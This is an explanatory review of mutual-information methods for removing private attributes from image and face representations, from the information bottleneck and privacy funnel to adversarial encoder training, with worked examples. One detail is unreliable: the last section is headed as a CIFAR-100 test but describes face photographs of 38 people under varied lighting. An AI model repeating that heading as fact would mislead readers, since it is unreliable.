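# Separating private from public information in learned image representations with mutual information

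## What an image representation reveals and how leakage is measured

An image representation is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a neural network computes from a picture for other software to use in place of the picture. For example, a phone might turn a photograph of its owner's face into such a list and send it to a cloud service that recognises smiles. The service never receives the photograph, but it may still be able to identify the owner, because numbers that distinguish a smile from a straight face tend to carry other information about the face. Researchers working on separating private from public information try to train the network to release numbers that are useful for the task but disclose little else. Much of this work measures the disclosure with mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication that measures, in bits, how much knowing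 one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

In *Deep Private-Feature Extraction*, Osia, Taheri and colleagues (2018) proposed a compromise that splits the analysis between phone and cloud. The service provider publishes the first part of its network, the user runs that part on the phone, and only the output goes to the cloud, where the provider completes the analysis. Osia and colleagues judged cryptographic methods, which would hide everything, not yet feasible for complex networks. In their test case, the provider was allowed to learn facial attributes but not identity. They did not have the phone work out an attribute such as "smiling" and send only that result, because the best classifier may be too heavy for a phone and a provider may not want to hand over its whole model.

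Networks learn such extra information even when they are not trained to. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network only to tell men from women and found that its representation also revealed race, although race and gender were almost uncorrelated in the pictures. The experiments in *ID2image* (2023) recovered even quite subtle smiles from the output of a face-recognition network, which should ignore expression because it does not change who a person is. *Beyond Identity* (2020) tested for as many as 113 attributes in face templates, the lists of numbers that a recognition system stores and compares with each new photograph.

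### Who could misuse the numbers

The recipient of an image representation may misuse it. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, give the example of a company that receives a face for identity verification and uses it to infer the person's race, which can lead to discrimination. An eavesdropper on the connection is also a risk. *Enable Portrait Privacy Protection in Photo Capturing and Sharing* (2014) warned that anyone who obtains a face's feature vector might match it with existing photos or even rebuild the picture. *Privacy-preserving Adversarial Facial Features* (2023) describes how a thief can reconstruct facial images from a stolen database of features, even though the features look nothing like faces. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, point out that whoever gets templates, by theft or by legitimate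 sharing, can infer gender and ethnicity that the person never disclosed.

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", with ten exceptions, including explicit consent. The article also covers biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. Under the GDPR's preamble, which VeraSafe's *Recital 51 Protecting sensitive personal data* reproduces, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them through specific technical means. A face-recognition encoder looks like one of those means, so the representation it produces can fall under a stricter rule than the photograph itself. These rules may loosen. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported in October 2026 that the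 member states wanted to allow sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training, with new safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and the change was not law.

### Codes and attributes

An encoder is a neural network that maps an image X to a list of numbers Z, called the representation or code. The task attribute T is what the recipient should learn from the code, such as whether the person is smiling. The private attribute S is the sensitive fact to protect, such as identity or ethnicity. Some systems produce two codes from each image. The owner shares the public code, Zt, and withholds, encrypts or deletes the private code, Zs, which gathers the sensitive information. Other systems produce a single code, Z, and share it.

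Leakage means what the shared code reveals about S, and utility means how well the code serves its purpose. Osia and colleagues call their shareable output a "private-feature", which can be confusing because the term refers to a public code, with private information removed.

### Leakage in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about S before seeing any code:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over the possible values s, and p(s) is the share of people who have each value. An attribute that splits a population into two equal halves has an entropy of 1 bit. A 90–10 split has only 0.47 bits, because guessing the larger group is right 90% of the time. The identity of one person out of 500 equally likely people has 8.97 bits.

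Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone has seen the code:

H(S|Z) = −Σ p(z) Σ p(s|z) log₂ p(s|z)

For each code value z, the inner sum is the entropy of S among the people who have that code, and the outer sum averages these entropies by how common each code is. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

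The mutual information between S and Z is never negative, is zero exactly when S and Z are independent, and cannot exceed the entropy H(S). It is also symmetric in S and Z.

Suppose 100 people are split into two equal groups, and an encoder gives each person a code of 0 or 1.

| | Code 0 | Code 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Group B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

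Before seeing a code, an attacker considers both groups equally likely, so H(S) is 1 bit. After seeing either code, the attacker can assign 80% probability to one group and 20% to the other, which leaves an entropy of 0.72 bits. The code therefore leaks 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The leakage would be zero if every cell held 25 people, and 1 bit if everyone in group A had code 0 and everyone in group B had code 1.

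Osia and colleagues used this quantity to write down what a good encoder is. In the symbols above, they looked for the encoder that makes

I(Z;T) − β I(Z;S)

as large as possible, where the positive number β sets how much task information a designer will give up to remove one bit of leakage. The formula is easy to write and hard to compute. A real code has hundreds of continuous coordinates and nobody knows its exact distribution, so no table of counts is available, and everything in practice depends on estimates or bounds.

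### Why no attacker can add information

Part of the appeal of mutual information is that it covers attackers whom the designer has never met. The reason is the data-processing inequality: no processing of a signal, random or deterministic, can increase the information that the signal carries about something else. In symbols, if S influences Z only through X, which one writes as the chain S → X → Z, then

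I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X)

A code can thus contain no more information about ethnicity than the photograph did. If an attacker has only the code Z and computes an output W from it, such as a guess or a reconstructed face, the chain becomes S → X → Z → W, so I(S;W) ≤ I(S;Z). If the code leaks 0.28 bits, no attack on it can yield more than 0.28 bits, however large the attacker's network is. This guarantee fails once the attacker knows something else about the person, such as an account name, because the output then depends on more than Z.

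In a design with two codes, the inequality implies that if the private code determines S completely, the public code can hold no more information about S than it shares with the private code. Driving I(Zs;Zt) towards zero therefore drives the leakage towards zero too.

Song and Shmatikov took codes from which training had supposedly removed a sensitive attribute, passed them through another network of their own, and found that a classifier then guessed the attribute better than before. The extra network added no information about the attribute, but rearranged what was there into a form the classifier could use more easily. An attacker's failure is therefore weak evidence that a code contains no information about the attribute, since the next attacker may be better at extracting it.

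### From bits to the attacker's error

A leakage of 0.28 bits means little to a person who wants to know how often a stranger will guess right. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, connects the two. Let S have k possible values, and let Pe be the probability that the attacker's guess is wrong. Then

H(S|Z) ≤ h(Pe) + Pe log₂(k − 1)

where h(Pe) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities Pe and 1 − Pe. The argument behind it divides the remaining uncertainty into two questions. Was the guess right? Settling that takes at most h(Pe) bits. If it was wrong, which of the other k − 1 values is the true one? That takes at most log₂(k − 1) bits, and the question arises only in a fraction Pe of cases. If a lot of uncertainty remains, the attacker must be wrong often.

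For an attribute with two equally common values, the second term vanishes and the inequality becomes h(Pe) ≥ 1 − I(S;Z). In the toy case this gives an error of at least 20%, which the best attacker achieves by guessing A at code 0 and B at code 1. A leakage of 0.01 bits would limit any attacker to 55.9% accuracy. With 500 equally likely identities and no leakage, accuracy is at most 0.2%, the same as a blind guess. One leaked bit raises this limit to about 19%.

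A shorter version is common in papers on privacy. The University of Toronto's *Privacy and Fairness in Model Partitioning*, which summarises work that Tianhang Zheng published in 2022, has it in this form, here in bits:

accuracy ≤ (I(S;Z) + 1) / log₂ k

The short form is easier to use but much weaker. For the 500 identities, it caps accuracy at 11% when nothing leaks and 22% when one bit leaks. For a two-valued attribute such as gender, the denominator is 1, so the cap is at least 100% and places no limit on an attacker. The short form also requires the values to be equally common, a condition the summary omits. If one of four ethnic groups makes up 90% of a population, the formula would cap an attacker at 50% when the code leaks nothing, although anyone can reach 90% by always guessing the largest group.

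Fano's inequality can also be used in reverse, to calculate a lower bound on leakage from an attack's measured accuracy. For example, if an attack is 80% accurate on two equal groups, the code must leak at least 0.28 bits. No attack can establish an upper bound on the leakage.

### Accuracy against guessing

The size of the largest group also matters outside Fano's inequality. An attacker's accuracy should be compared with how well the attacker would have done without the code, and the natural baseline is to guess the most common class every time. In Song and Shmatikov's gender networks, an attacker read race from the codes with 62% accuracy, against a baseline of 43%, and identity with 34% accuracy, against a baseline of 1.4%. Identity therefore leaked more than race relative to the baseline, even though the attacker's raw accuracy was lower.

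Stadler and colleagues put the baseline into the measure itself. Their gain is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio, the accuracy of the best possible attacker who sees the code divided by the accuracy of the best guess without it. If one puts Song and Shmatikov's accuracies into that ratio, the gain is 0.55 bits for race and 4.57 bits for identity. (These bits count doublings of accuracy and are not interchangeable with bits of mutual information. In the toy case the gain is 0.68 bits and the mutual information 0.28.)

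Comparing an attacker's accuracy with that of always guessing the majority class can miss a leak when the classes are very unequal. Suppose 10 of 100 people belong to a minority. The encoder gives code 1 to 20 people, 8 of them from the minority, and code 0 to the other 80, 2 of them from the minority. An attacker who wants the highest accuracy guesses "majority" for everyone, since even at code 1 the majority is ahead by 12 to 8. The attacker is therefore right 90% of the time, no better than without the code. But code 1 raises the probability that a person belongs to the minority from 10% to 40%, and the mutual information between the code and group membership is 0.14 bits.

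Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, does catch this. An attacker who reads code 1 as "minority" correctly labels 80% of the minority and 87% of the majority, so the balanced accuracy is 83%, compared with 50% for chance. Öztürk and colleagues measure leakage this way and report the result for the strongest of four kinds of attacker. In their tests, chance is 50% for gender and 25% for an ethnicity label with four groups.

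### A small average can hide full exposure

Mutual information has its own weakness. It is an average, so it can be small even when the codes fully reveal some people's group. Suppose S again splits the population into equal halves, and an encoder writes the group into the code of 1% of people and gives everyone else the same blank code. The uncertainty stays at 1 bit for the 99% and drops to zero for the 1%, so H(S|Z) is 0.99 bits and the leakage is 0.01 bits. Among a million users, whoever holds the codes knows the group of 10,000 people for certain and can see which 10,000 they are.

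Another encoder could spread the same 0.01 bits evenly, so that an attacker guesses right 55.9% of the time for every person but is never certain. Most people would call the first encoder more dangerous for those it exposes, yet mutual information is the same for both. Attack accuracy is an even worse measure here because it makes the first encoder look safer, with the attacker right only 50.5% of the time overall.

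Some measures do detect such exposure, including maximal leakage, which Stadler and colleagues use. It measures the largest gain an attacker could make in guessing any attribute, beyond what the task label already gives away. Ignoring the label, the encoder that exposes 1% of people has a maximal leakage of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the population is divided into 200 equal classes, with the exposed members of group A as one class, the exposed members of group B as another, and everyone else in the remaining 198, a blind guess at someone's class is right once in 200 times. With the code, the attacker can identify the two exposed classes with certainty and guess the same remaining class for everyone else. Those guesses are right three times in 200, and the leakage is the logarithm of that threefold gain.

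Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, with no averaging over people. It requires that changing any one record in a dataset multiply the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor, e^ε. Its local version applies the same limit to any two inputs, here any two photographs. The encoder that exposes 1% of people fails the local test for every finite ε, because a code that is certain for one photograph is impossible for another. But the test also applies to a smiling and an unsmiling face, so a strict ε obscures whether a person is smiling along with everything else.

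## From the information bottleneck to the privacy funnel, 1999 to 2014

An encoder that preserves a person's smile but removes their identity needs an objective that treats the two differently. The first such objectives came from work on data compression. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) looked for the shortest description of a signal that still predicts another variable. Their first example was the information a face image provides about the name of the person in it, so identity was what they wanted to keep.

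Shannon's theory of lossy compression needs a distortion function, which scores how bad each error is. Nobody knows the right function for speech or faces. Tishby and colleagues instead used a second variable to define what counts as an error. If the aim is to recognise words, for example, the second variable is the transcript, which has far less entropy than the sound wave. The parts of the recording that matter are those that help predict the transcript.

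### Keeping what predicts the task

For an image X, a code Z and a task attribute T, the information bottleneck is the encoder that makes

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;T)

as small as possible. The encoder may be random, so it amounts to a table of probabilities p(z|x), the chance that image x receives code z. The multiplier β sets how many bits of detail about the image a designer will store to gain one bit about the task. At β = 0 every image receives the same code, and as β grows the code becomes more and more detailed.

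Tishby and colleagues showed that the best encoder satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) · 2^(−β D(x,z))

where D(x,z) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(t|x) and p(t|z). It measures, in bits, how far the prediction of T from the code departs from the prediction of T from the image. Since p(t|z) itself depends on the encoder, the equation has to be solved by repetition. One starts with a guess at the encoder, computes how common each code is and what it predicts about T, moves each image towards the codes whose predictions match its own, and starts again. Two photographs that look nothing alike end up with the same code if they support the same prediction. All of this assumes that the designer knows the joint distribution of X and T. Tishby and colleagues left the problem of learning it from samples to other work.

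Compression removes some private information as a by-product, but it can leave a lot behind. Suppose S and T are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, they agree in 90% of images, and the image reveals both. Of every 100 images, 45 have S = T = 0, 45 have S = T = 1, and 5 have each of the two mismatched combinations. The image holds 1 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits about the pair, where 0.469 is h(0.1), the uncertainty left about one bit after learning the other.

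For any β above 1, the bottleneck releases T itself, which takes 1 bit and drops the other 0.469. (Nothing scores better, because I(X;Z) is never smaller than I(Z;T).) This code leaks

I(S;T) = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits

about S, and an attacker who guesses that S equals T is right 90% of the time. Compressing further would not help without also losing T, because the leak comes from T.

### Naming what to discard

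In 2002 Chechik and Tishby, in *Extracting Relevant Structures with Side Information*, added a variable for the encoder to avoid. They were thinking of noise. A biologist who looks for genes linked to a disease, for example, may find patterns that also occur in healthy tissue, and it is often easier to supply examples of the unwanted patterns than to define the wanted ones. With S as the unwanted variable, their encoder minimises

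I(X;Z) − β [I(Z;T) − γ I(Z;S)]

The multiplier β still sets the trade-off between compression and extraction. The new multiplier, γ, sets how many bits about T are needed to offset one bit about S, and γ = 0 gives back the original bottleneck. When β is very large, the compression term becomes negligible and the encoder maximises I(Z;T) − γ I(Z;S), which is the objective of Osia and colleagues with γ in place of their β.

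Chechik and Tishby assumed that the designer knows the joint distributions of X with T and of X with S, and that T and S are independent given X. The solution again comes from repeated updates, but these no longer always converge because some settings of the multipliers have no solution.

Chechik and Tishby mainly tested their method by sorting messages from two newsgroups, one about PC hardware and one about Mac hardware. They used messages from four science newsgroups as the irrelevant material. The program grouped the 2,000 most frequent words into clusters, kept the clusters that were most distinctive of the hardware groups, and used those to sort the messages. Mean accuracy rose from about 55% with the plain bottleneck to about 63% with their method, where chance is 50%. They did not measure how much information about the unwanted variable remained in the clusters, and a privacy application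 would need that measurement.

### The privacy funnel

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, turned the problem into one about privacy. A user has private data S and other data X correlated with it, and wants to give an analyst something useful derived from X. The analyst is both the rightful recipient and the possible attacker. The privacy funnel is the encoder that solves

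minimise I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R

The threshold R is the number of bits about X that the user wants to disclose. Replacing the threshold with a multiplier α gives the objective of maximising I(X;Z) − α I(S;Z), where a larger α reduces leakage but also loses detail. The funnel keeps I(X;Z) large and I(S;Z) small, which is the reverse of what the bottleneck would do with S in place of T. Makhdoumi and colleagues pointed out that the bottleneck's repeated updates could converge to a solution to either problem, or to neither, so they wrote a new algorithm.

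The algorithm starts with a separate code for every value of X. At each step it merges the pair of codes that lowers the leakage most without pushing I(X;Z) below R, and it stops when no such merger is possible. Each merger is the best available, but the final code may not be the best overall. Like its predecessors, the algorithm needs a known joint distribution, here of S and X. Makhdoumi and colleagues ran it on the 1994 US census, with age and income bracket as the private data and age, gender and education as the data to release. For each level of disclosure they computed one code with low leakage and one with high leakage, to show how much leakage depends on the choice of code.

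They also gave a reason to minimise mutual information even when the attacker cares about something else. If the attacker's loss never exceeds L in size, then seeing the code lowers the expected loss by at most

2√2 · L · √I(S;Z)

with I(S;Z) in natural units, where 1 bit is 0.693. Take a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. A leakage of 0.01 bits then limits the attacker's gain to 24 percentage points. Fano's inequality gives 5.9 points for two equally common values, so the new bound is loose, but it covers every bounded loss.

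The funnel counts every bit about X as equally useful, which is a weakness for anyone with a specific task in mind. On the two correlated bits with R = 0.4, the merging algorithm first merges the codes for the two kinds of matching image, then the codes for the two kinds of mismatched image. The final code records only whether S and T agree. It holds 0.469 bits about X, more than the required 0.4. Agreement is equally common for either value of S and for either value of T, so the code leaks nothing about S, but the recipient also learns nothing about T.

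### Two correlated bits with no leakage

If the objective asks for information about T, a code can do better than this and still leak nothing. The condition I(S;Z) = 0, known as perfect privacy, requires each code to be equally common among images with S = 0 and images with S = 1. The best an encoder can do for the two bits, per 100 images, is this:

| | Code "0" | Blank | Code "1" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
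| S = 0, T = 0 | 5 | 40 | 0 | 45 |
| S = 0, T = 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| S = 1, T = 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| S = 1, T = 1 | 0 | 40 | 5 | 45 |

A code that reveals T = 0 can go only to images with T = 0. Of those, 45 have S = 0 but only 5 have S = 1, so a code balanced on S can cover 5 of each. The same holds for T = 1, which makes 20 images in all. The other 80 receive a blank code and are evenly split on both S and T. The recipient gets 1 bit about T in 20% of cases and nothing in the rest, so I(Z;T) = 0.2 bits. A guess at T is right for the 20 revealed images and for half of the 80 blank ones, or 60% of the time.

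No other code beats this. For any code value, let q be the share of its images that have T = 1. Half of its images have S = 1, because the code is balanced. If S and T agreed in all of them, q would be ½, so q differs from ½ by at most the share of images where they disagree. That share averages 10% over all code values, so the average gap between q and ½ is at most 0.1. The best guess at T is right with probability ½ plus that average gap, or at most 60%. A code value gives 1 − h(q) bits of information about T, which is at most twice its gap, so the average is at most 0.2 bits.

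Revealing T for a random 20% of the images would also give the recipient 0.2 bits about T, but it would leak 0.2 × 0.531 = 0.106 bits about S. The balanced code avoids this leak by revealing T for every mismatched image and for only one in nine of the matching ones.

Zero leakage here loses 0.8 of the 1 bit about T. The balanced code scores 0.2 on I(Z;T) − γ I(Z;S) for any γ, while releasing T scores 1 − 0.531γ, which is higher when γ is below 1.51. The protection also depends on the attacker having only the code. Every blank image has S = T, so an attacker who already knows T from another source can read S from a blank with certainty, whereas T alone would leave a 10% chance of error.

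### When zero leakage leaves something useful

The balanced code works only because the encoder receives S. *Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy* (2023) distinguishes this setting, full data observation, from public data observation, where the encoder receives only the useful data. For these two bits, an encoder that received only T could not hide S completely and remain useful. Let a and b be the probabilities that it issues some code when T is 0 and when T is 1. That code appears with probability 0.9a + 0.1b among images with S = 0 and 0.1a + 0.9b among images with S = 1. These probabilities are equal only if a = b, in which case the code is unrelated to T.

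*On Perfect Privacy* (2017) found the same contrast when the private and useful variables are jointly Gaussian, that is, when they together follow a bell-shaped distribution. A code with zero leakage can have some utility if the encoder sees both variables, but none if it sees only the useful one. The paper also showed that finding the best zero-leakage code is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably.

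*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) gives a more general answer. It maximises I(Z;T) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R and I(S;Z) = 0. A constant code always meets both constraints but reveals nothing about T. Receiving a code value changes the probabilities that the recipient assigns to the possible images. A useful code with zero leakage exists exactly when some such change alters the distribution of T but not that of S. Equivalently, the null space of the matrix P(S|X) must contain a vector that lies outside the null space of P(T|X).

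In the two-bit example, one such change replaces images that have S = 0 and T = 0 with images that have S = 0 and T = 1. An encoder that sees only T has no equivalent, because any change in the proportions of T also shifts S. (The condition printed in the 2026 paper is stricter, as it asks for a vector perpendicular to the whole null space of P(T|X). The distribution in the paper's own experiment fails that test and still allows useful codes.)

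The condition is easier to meet when the task attribute has many more values than the private one. Suppose the task is to recognise 500 equally common people, and the private attribute is ethnicity, which divides them into four groups of 125. An encoder could number the people in each group from 1 to 125 and release only that number. This reveals nothing about ethnicity and keeps 6.97 of the 8.97 bits of identity, which narrows the search to four candidates, one from each group. The guarantee covers only the attribute the designer names. Stadler and colleagues proved in 2024 that a useful code must leak something beyond its task.

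Zhong and colleagues tested their algorithm on a made-up source X with four values in two pairs. The private attribute S depends only on the pair, and one value of T is 20 percentage points more likely for the first member of each pair than for the second. A code can therefore record "first" or "second" without leaking anything about S, and by calculation it keeps 0.039 of the 0.050 bits that the source holds about T. The algorithm kept leakage at zero to within machine precision and lost only a little utility compared with ordinary bottleneck methods. Zhong and colleagues made zero leakage a constraint because a designer using a penalty would have to search for the multiplier that achieves zero leakage. Their method still needs a full table of probabilities for X, S and T, which nobody can write down for photographs.

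### Training the funnel on face embeddings

*Deep Variational Privacy Funnel* (Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel, 2024) replaced the table with neural networks and labelled examples. Its X is already a representation, an embedding of 512 numbers that a trained face-recognition network computes from a photograph. A second network, the encoder, converts the embedding into a new code Z, and the system releases only Z. The private attribute is gender or race, and the attacker may know exactly how the encoder works.

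Since S influences Z only through X, the leakage is the information that Z holds about X, minus the part that remains once S is known. That gives

I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − H(X|S) + H(X|S,Z)

For the balanced two-bit code, the three terms are 0.469, 0.469 and 0, and the leakage comes out as zero. For embeddings, the middle term depends only on the data, and networks can bound the other two from above. I(X;Z) is at most the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output for one embedding and a reference distribution, such as a standard bell curve. H(X|S,Z) is at most the average loss, in log-probability, of a decoder that rebuilds the embedding from the code and the private attribute together. Therefore

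I(S;Z) ≤ divergence from the reference + decoder's loss − H(X|S)

Lowering the first two terms favours a short code that can rebuild the embedding when combined with S. Such a code has little room to repeat what is already in S. However, nobody knows H(X|S) for real embeddings, so the bound can guide training but does not give a numerical limit on how much the code leaks about S.

The results in the 2024 paper come from a second objective, which estimates leakage as H(S) minus the loss of a classifier that predicts S from Z. This estimate can only understate the true leakage, because a better classifier might find more. Training repeats six steps. The first updates the encoder, the classifier and a decoder that rebuilds X from Z. The others train discriminators, networks that learn to distinguish real samples from generated ones, and use them to keep the codes and the decoder's outputs close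 to their intended distributions. The published formula for the first step updates both the encoder and the classifier towards worse predictions of S. A classifier trained this way detects leaks poorly, so the evidence for privacy has to come from a separate attack after training.

For that attack, Razeghi and colleagues trained a support vector classifier to predict the attribute from the finished codes. They measured utility as the share of genuine face pairs that the system accepts at a lenient threshold, one that also lets through 10% of impostors. The table shows results for one recogniser, with gender as the private attribute, from the extended version, *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel, 2024). The gender labels come from FairFace, a dataset with almost equal numbers of men and women.

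| Numbers in the code | α | Genuine pairs accepted | Estimated leakage | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, unprotected | none | 99.6% | 0.96 bits | 92.7% |
| 512 | 0.1 | 93.8% | 0.68 bits | 91.7% |
| 512 | 10 | 61.0% | 0.59 bits | 60.5% |
| 128 | 0.1 | 98.0% | 0.43 bits | 89.0% |
| 128 | 1 | 86.1% | 0.41 bits | 86.0% |
| 128 | 10 | 61.1% | 0.28 bits | 63.7% |

At α = 10, the attack's accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but the system rejected almost 40% of genuine pairs. With a different recogniser and representations of 128 numbers, gender accuracy fell to 54.6%, but the system accepted only 21% of genuine pairs, compared with 10% if it accepted pairs at random. On Morph, a mostly male dataset, the attack's accuracy dropped from 99.6% to about 84.5%. The entropy of the labels implies that always guessing "male" would score about the same.

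Race was harder to hide. On FairFace, the attack classified faces into six racial groups with 73% to 78% accuracy at α = 10, compared with 75% to 77% on the unprotected embeddings. The extended version also tested the objective built on the upper bound. With that objective, the recogniser in the table accepted more genuine pairs (68%) at 512 numbers and α = 10, but the attack identified gender correctly 79.5% of the time.

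The leakage estimates do not fit these accuracies. By Fano's inequality, an attack that identifies race with 76% accuracy on FairFace means that the code leaks at least 1.1 bits, yet the estimates at α = 10 are all below 0.9. For gender, the estimate is high relative to the attack's accuracy. The best attacker's error is at most half the remaining entropy, so if the code leaked 0.59 bits, the best attacker would be right at least 79% of the time. The attack in the table was right 60.5% of the time. Either the estimate is too high or the support vector classifier missed much of the gender information in the code. A 2026 comparison has since tested the method against newly trained attackers.

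Shortening the code gave a better trade-off between privacy and recognition than raising α. At α = 0.1, going from 512 numbers to 128 lowered the attack's accuracy by 2.7 points and raised the acceptance rate by 4.2. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 at 128 numbers lowered the attack's accuracy by another 3 points, but also lowered the acceptance rate by 12. A short code also offers some protection for attributes that nobody listed, because I(S;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z) for any attribute S of the data, as Razeghi and colleagues note. But this limit is too high to help much in face recognition, because picking out one person among a million takes about 20 bits, while gender and a six-way race label together need fewer than four.

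## Training an encoder against an attribute classifier, from 2015

A trained classifier can replace the table of probabilities that the original bottleneck and funnel need. If a network has had enough training to learn the private attribute from the code but still predicts it badly, the code may hold little information about it. A designer can therefore train the encoder to make the network predict badly. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) applied this idea to private information in images. They credited it to a 1991 method of Schmidhuber's, which makes each part of a code unpredictable from the other parts.

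In a modest image experiment, they printed text at random places on half of about 10,000 greyscale portraits, then trained a network to reproduce each image so that an adversary could not detect whether the original had text. The network learned to paint over the text, even though the training data never included the same face both with and without it. They left removing more pervasive attributes, such as gender, to later work.

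### Three networks, updated in turn

The usual design has an encoder, a task classifier and a training adversary. From a code z, the adversary computes a probability q(s|z) for each value of the private attribute, and the task classifier computes r(t|z) for each value of the task attribute. The loss of each is its cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability:

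L_S = average of −log₂ q(s|z)

L_T = average of −log₂ r(t|z)

Training alternates between two steps on batches of labelled images. In the adversary's step the encoder stays fixed, and the adversary's weights move so as to lower L_S. In the encoder's step the adversary stays fixed, and the encoder and the task classifier move so as to lower

L_T − λ L_S

The multiplier λ sets the trade-off between the two. The minus sign makes the encoder change the code in whatever direction worsens the adversary's predictions. Edwards and Storkey noted that without L_T, the encoder could produce the same code for every image. They also added a decoder's error in rebuilding the image, for cases where the code should serve more than one task.

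The encoder and the adversary have to stay roughly matched, because an adversary that is too good gives the encoder only weak gradients and one that is too poor gives it uninformative ones. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy passed 90% and the encoder's training when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped.

The timing of the updates matters too. In *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018) compared alternating with simultaneous updates on digits handwritten by 30 people. The task was to recognise the digit while hiding the writer's identity. With simultaneous updates, training ended at random in either light or very heavy anonymisation, with little in between. Alternating over several full passes through the data gave a usable range of compromises.

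### What the adversary's loss measures

The estimate of leakage that Razeghi and colleagues used, H(S) minus a classifier's loss, rests on an identity that holds for any adversary:

L_S = H(S|Z) + average of D(p(s|z) ‖ q(s|z))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of S given the code and the ones the adversary assigns. A divergence is never negative, so L_S is at least H(S|Z), and therefore

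H(S) − L_S ≤ I(S;Z)

The left side is a lower bound on the leakage, and the gap between the two sides equals the adversary's average divergence from the true probabilities. In the earlier example, each code value makes one of two equal groups 80% likely, so the code leaks 0.28 bits about the group. The table shows the bound for adversaries that assign different probabilities to the likelier group.

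| Probability given to the likelier group | Loss L_S | Leakage implied, H(S) − L_S |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 60% | 0.85 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| 20% | 1.92 bits | −0.92 bits |

The code is the same in every row. Training an encoder to raise L_S reduces a lower bound on how much the code leaks. The bound can fall because the code leaks less or because the adversary has become worse at predicting the private attribute from it. Distinguishing these cases requires a better adversary, and *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) suggests training against a series of increasingly strong ones.

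### Making the adversary wrong or making it unsure

Raising L_S means maximising the adversary's error, and for an attribute with two values that can go badly astray. Suppose the encoder gives code 1 to everyone in group A and code 0 to everyone in group B, and the adversary has learned this. The encoder can now swap the two codes. The fixed adversary becomes wrong about every person, and if it was 99% confident its loss is 6.64 bits, far above the 1 bit of blind guessing. The code still leaks the full 1 bit, since anyone who inverts the adversary's answers is right every time. Tartaglione (2022), in *Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks*, gives this as the reason not to maximise the adversary's cross-entropy. (With 500 identities the problem almost vanishes, because a wrong answer rules out only one of them.)

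This outcome is impossible in theory because an optimal adversary would never be wrong all the time. During training, however, the encoder is updated against an adversary that is a few steps behind. The adversary relearns the swapped codes, the encoder swaps them back, and the process can repeat in a cycle.

Feutry and colleagues capped the penalty by training the encoder to minimise the absolute difference between the adversary's loss and the loss the same predictions would have on labels drawn at random from the population. If the adversary's loss rises above that level, the encoder is trained to lower it. On computer-drawn faces of six characters, accuracy at naming the character fell from 99.97% to 63.63%, against 19.83% for guessing, while accuracy at naming the facial expression fell only from 97.36% to 96.05%. On 213 photographs of ten women, identification fell from 45% to 22%, but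 expression recognition fell much more than it had on the drawn faces, from 39% to 26%. These identification rates come from the adversary used in training.

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, changed the encoder's goal from error to uncertainty. The adversary still minimises L_S, but the encoder and the task classifier now minimise

L_T − α × average entropy of q(·|z)

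The entropy is highest when the adversary gives every value the same probability. Roy and Boddeti illustrate the difference with three possible values, of which the first is true. An adversary that assigns them 33%, 17% and 50% has the same loss as one that assigns 33% to each, but the uneven prediction is more informative and has lower entropy, 1.46 bits rather than 1.58. An adversary that is confidently wrong also has low entropy, so the encoder no longer benefits from swapping codes. The encoder's step also needs no private labels, which helps when the designer does not have them for every image.

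For a perfectly trained adversary the two goals are the same, since its average loss and its average entropy both equal H(S|Z). In practice the adversary is always imperfect, and the two goals then change the encoder in different ways. In a toy game with three one-weight networks, Roy and Boddeti found that maximising error could circle the solution without reaching it, while maximising entropy converged. Their result that the best encoder makes the adversary assign equal probability to every value holds only if the values are equally common. If 90% of people belong to one of two groups, a good adversary given a code that leaks nothing will assign probabilities of 90% and 10%.

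Öztürk and colleagues still used the maximum-entropy objective in 2026, penalising the encoder with the classifier's entropy. They also trained the classifier on codes from earlier steps. A variant called focal entropy adapts the objective to face identities.

### The CIFAR-100 test

Roy and Boddeti tested both goals, maximising error and maximising entropy, by freezing the encoder and training a new attacker on its codes. They used photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, with identity as the task and lighting as the private attribute. Accuracy on identity was 89% with both goals. The attacker classified the lighting correctly 57% of the time after maximising error and 40% after maximising entropy.

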